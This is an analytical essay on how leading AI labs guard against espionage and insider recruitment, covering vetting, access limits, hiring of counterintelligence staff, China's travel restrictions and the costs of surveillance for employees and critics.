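OpenAI restricted access to sensitive information and vetted staff more closely in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report. The changes sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that January, allegedly trained with ChatGPT data. Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, doesn't require a source inside the lab, so fear of recruitment may not have been the main reason for the changes.

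McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes a policy OpenAI calls "information tenting", which sharply limits who can see sensitive algorithms and which projects people can discuss in shared spaces. The company also installed fingerprint scanners and began using computers that never connect to the internet.

The Financial Times reported on the subject again on 24 November 2026, citing a person familiar with each company's plans. According to Constantin's summary, OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff in "internal risk" roles. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

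OpenAI told the newspaper that it treats protecting its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". Anthropic said it has strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

The Korea Daily reports that Anthropic requires several employees to authorise access to core datasets. Since 2018 Google has used an AI system called Facade to search logs of staff activity and document access for suspicious behaviour. Workers at leading labs have to use privacy screens on public transport and wipe whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them.

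Some OpenAI employees thought their company was slow to act. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

### What the hiring figures measure

The labs' job adverts describe the daily work better than the stories about turnstiles do. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (Miao Zheng, 2026), a Chinese article on these jobs, describes an Anthropic post for an insider-risk investigator whose first priority is the company's people, ahead of its data and infrastructure. The investigator follows up technical alerts, assesses outside threats to employees and conducts "sensitive interviews". OpenAI wants a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, for a base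 salary of $230,400 to $500,000. In early 2024 it advertised for an investigator with three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000.

Revelio Labs, a company that tracks workforces, counted counterintelligence hires at Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters published the counts, and Ma repeats them. Anthropic hired nine people in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, so the two labs' 55 hires in 2026 probably cost them $11 million to $28 million a year in salaries.

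These figures measure concern and budget, not the number of approaches. A lab might also hire more investigators because it was about to go public. Anthropic has grown quickly, and a company that doubles in size will hire more security staff even if the danger to each employee stays the same.

A fall in reports of suspicious contacts does not necessarily mean that foreign attempts to get sensitive information are becoming rarer. IANS reports that American defence contractors and other cleared organisations sent DCSA about 22,000 of these reports in its latest year, down from about 32,000. But the number of incidents in which the agency identified such an attempt rose from about 2,700 to 2,900.

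### The engineer at the gym

The most relevant public account of a lab detecting an approach comes from an engineer in Google's AI division, who spoke anonymously to the New York Times. As IANS relays it, a woman approached him at a New York gym in 2026 and claimed to come from a small Californian town near where he grew up. She later suggested lunch near his hotel. He felt something was off and alerted Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy.

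This is better evidence than most, because a second person confirmed the account and the engineer works on AI. But Google's reasons for suspecting her aren't public, and the account doesn't show that she asked about his work. The contact also began in person, so this isn't an example of online cultivation. The account does support the claim that somebody profiled and approached him, if the town near his childhood home wasn't a coincidence.

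A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honeytraps had nearly doubled in a year. The estimate didn't include a starting figure, so it could mean a rise from two to four. Google had given staff new advice that year, which may have prompted more reports.

Expensive monitoring systems can miss cultivation because it usually starts on a personal phone, on a social network or at an event. The company's logs may show nothing unless the employee opens a file they don't need.

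| Measure | Can it reveal or prevent cultivation? | Can it limit the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting before hiring | Only if the relationship already exists | Hardly |
| Need-to-know access | It makes the right target harder to find | Yes, each person knows less |
| Separate offices | They reduce overheard secrets, not outside contact | Yes |
| Several people authorising access | No | It hinders copying, but not talking |
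| Log monitoring | Rarely, unless the contact uses company systems | It may catch unusual copying |
| Confidential reporting and interviews | Yes, if staff are willing to talk | Yes, by showing what a source revealed |

Vetting has limits. According to Dwoskin and colleagues, Abdulrahman Alfozan had attended MIT, obtained a green card and lived in the United States for more than a decade before OpenAI hired him. He has pleaded not guilty to planting the recorder. Even if he did it, he would probably have looked like an excellent candidate in an ordinary background check.

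Log monitoring doesn't reliably stop copying either. Google had been using Facade for about four years when Linwei Ding began uploading the company's confidential files, and he continued for 11 months. Public accounts don't show whether the system missed him or somebody failed to act on an alert.

Limiting access is more useful against a patient recruiter. Suppose 400 of a lab's 2,000 technical staff know a valuable training method, and the lab cuts that to 40. A recruiter who picked staff at random would then have to win over an average of 50 people, rather than five, to find one who knew the method. If each took 26 weeks, the work would rise from 130 weeks to 1,300. A real recruiter would do better than chance, because job titles offer clues and the first source can name colleagues. But he would still have to search longer, and each extra approach is another chance for someone to report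 him.

Executives are harder to protect because they can overrule the people protecting them. Miao writes that Nvidia spent nearly $4 million on Jensen Huang's physical security in its 2026 financial year, but that this didn't address his relationship with a suspected Chinese asset. A security headhunter quoted in the article complained that executives do as they like because security teams can't veto their decisions.

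### China's limits on travel

China also restricts people who build AI, mainly by limiting their travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, and that American authorities might detain executives as bargaining chips.

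The controls have since become stricter. Bloomberg reported that China had limited foreign travel by top specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of 2026. By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission even for short trips abroad, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary.

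Broader Chinese border rules took effect on 15 September, while China and the United States were accusing each other of stealing technological capabilities, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The rules let officials stop citizens from leaving the country for breaking technology export regulations in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. China's internet regulator said the rules target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

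It is tempting to conclude that Beijing expects foreign spies to cultivate its AI staff, perhaps because it knows how its own services work. The 2025 report gives some support to this, since it mentions a fear that travellers would talk. But the restrictions also fit other motives:

- Keeping talent: an engineer who can't travel can't easily take a job in California. The rule on families fits this motive especially well, because a founder whose spouse and children are still in China is likely to come back.
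- Keeping companies: officials became more worried about losing technology and people after Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI startup with Chinese roots, for $2 billion. China blocked the deal in April 2026.
- Preventing arrests: a government that fears for its executives abroad has a reason to keep them at home even if they know no secrets.

Travel limits are also a poor defence against online cultivation, since a recruiter can message someone in Hangzhou as easily as someone in San Francisco, though China may have other controls on online contact. The travel rules alone are fairly weak evidence that China sees its AI staff as targets for spies, and much stronger evidence that it thinks their knowledge is worth keeping in the country.

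The policy may also backfire. Bloomberg concluded that it could make ambitious specialists choose early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave. Some would presumably leave before they became important enough for anyone to stop them.

### Private lives and slower research

American companies can't stop their staff from leaving the country, but some security experts want them to look much further into employees' lives. Michael Evanoff, the security chief of the camera company Verkada and a former US assistant secretary of state, recommends that companies whose work affects national security should check candidates' finances, social ties and social media, and use lie detectors if necessary. Miao reports that Evanoff would also repeat the financial checks after hiring. Federal law bars most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests, with some exceptions.

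Financial checks could reveal an employee with sudden debts or unexplained income, but they would also create a file useful to a hostile recruiter. Cathedral, a startup in Anthropic's programme for finding security flaws, attacked the outside software that Anthropic used for personnel, customer records and IT. In under 12 hours, its AI agent reached meeting notes, salaries, job offers and messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said the test affected only "limited" systems and no model weights or code. Salaries and job offers would still help a recruiter judge who might be tempted by money, and a list of employees' debts would help more.

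The focus on highly paid engineers may also lead companies to overlook other workers. Boguslaw reports in The American Prospect that the guards who patrol OpenAI's and Anthropic's campuses authorised a strike in 2026, and their union's president asked who could live in San Francisco on $22 an hour. A lab that fears what a cleaner might read on a whiteboard should probably also worry about low pay among people with keys to the building, though there is no reason to think guards are less honest than engineers.

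Secrecy inside a lab slows research, and the most harm may come from teams not hearing about each other's failed experiments. Suppose secrecy leads researchers to waste one experiment in ten on something another team has already tried. If progress depends on the number of useful experiments, the lab loses about a tenth of its progress, or five weeks a year. A leaked method that cuts computing needs to a third would save a rival about seven months. If a rival's gain hurts the lab as much as an equal loss of its own progress, secrecy would have to prevent one such leak every six years to make up for the slower research. That seems plausible for a lab's few best methods, but not for everything its researchers know. A lab could reduce the waste by sharing lists of failed experiments more widely than the methods that worked.

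Some precautions also treat people unequally. IANS reports that certain companies discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. Such a rule would deny honest men career opportunities because of their sex and marital status, and it wouldn't protect married men, who may be easier to blackmail over an affair. Financial checks could affect foreign staff more, even if the lab never asks about nationality, because they are more likely to have overseas accounts or send money to relatives.

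In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told US agencies to offer willing AI companies help vetting staff. That could give the companies information they can't get themselves, but an employee the government flags may have no way to see or challenge the reason.

### Leaks, critics and the people who report approaches

On 1 October 2026, the day after OpenAI staff found the hidden recorder, the company parted ways with three safety researchers. It said they had violated protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. No public evidence connects them with the recorder or a foreign government.

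Miao relays press reports that OpenAI's security team looked at the researchers' personal phones during a leak investigation and found that they had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to an outside safety researcher. The messages were gone, and all three denied leaking. Dent (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that they warned the firings may have a "chilling" effect on employees. OpenAI replied that it had dismissed them for breaking clear rules, not for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the messages contained.

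The dispute shows why insider-risk teams have difficulty detecting recruitment. A spy's source may use disappearing messages, but so may a whistleblower or an employee chatting with a friend at another lab. Cultivation is most likely to leave evidence on an employee's private phone, yet a search of that phone is among the most intrusive a company can make.

An earlier case should make labs careful not to mistake critics for threats. In early 2023 a hacker entered an internal OpenAI forum and took details of its AI designs from employees' posts. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the police, because no customer data was stolen and executives didn't think a foreign government was involved. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an employee, then warned the board in a memo that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign theft. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, saying he had leaked information,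 and he called the decision politically motivated.

Labs also watch outside critics. Boguslaw objects that the Anthropic advert that mentions states targeting AI companies also lists "activism" as a threat to investigate. Anthropic's security staff have described using a monitoring service to steer an executive around a protest. The company also tracks "persons of interest" whose behaviour worries it. Anthropic didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

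Boguslaw calls this surveillance of dissent, which seems too strong for some of his examples. Avoiding a protest is ordinary security work, and Anthropic had good reason to call the police about a man who told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights". But listing peaceful activism alongside spying encourages analysts to look for links between them. Employees who sympathise with the protesters could reasonably wonder whether the company is watching them too.

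A lab could reduce that fear by having different staff handle reports of suspicious contacts and leak investigations, and by promising in writing to keep their records separate unless someone knowingly sold secrets. The lab would lose some leads. But the Google engineer had to tell his employer about a woman who had invited him to lunch, and few people would volunteer that to a team they suspected of reading their private messages.
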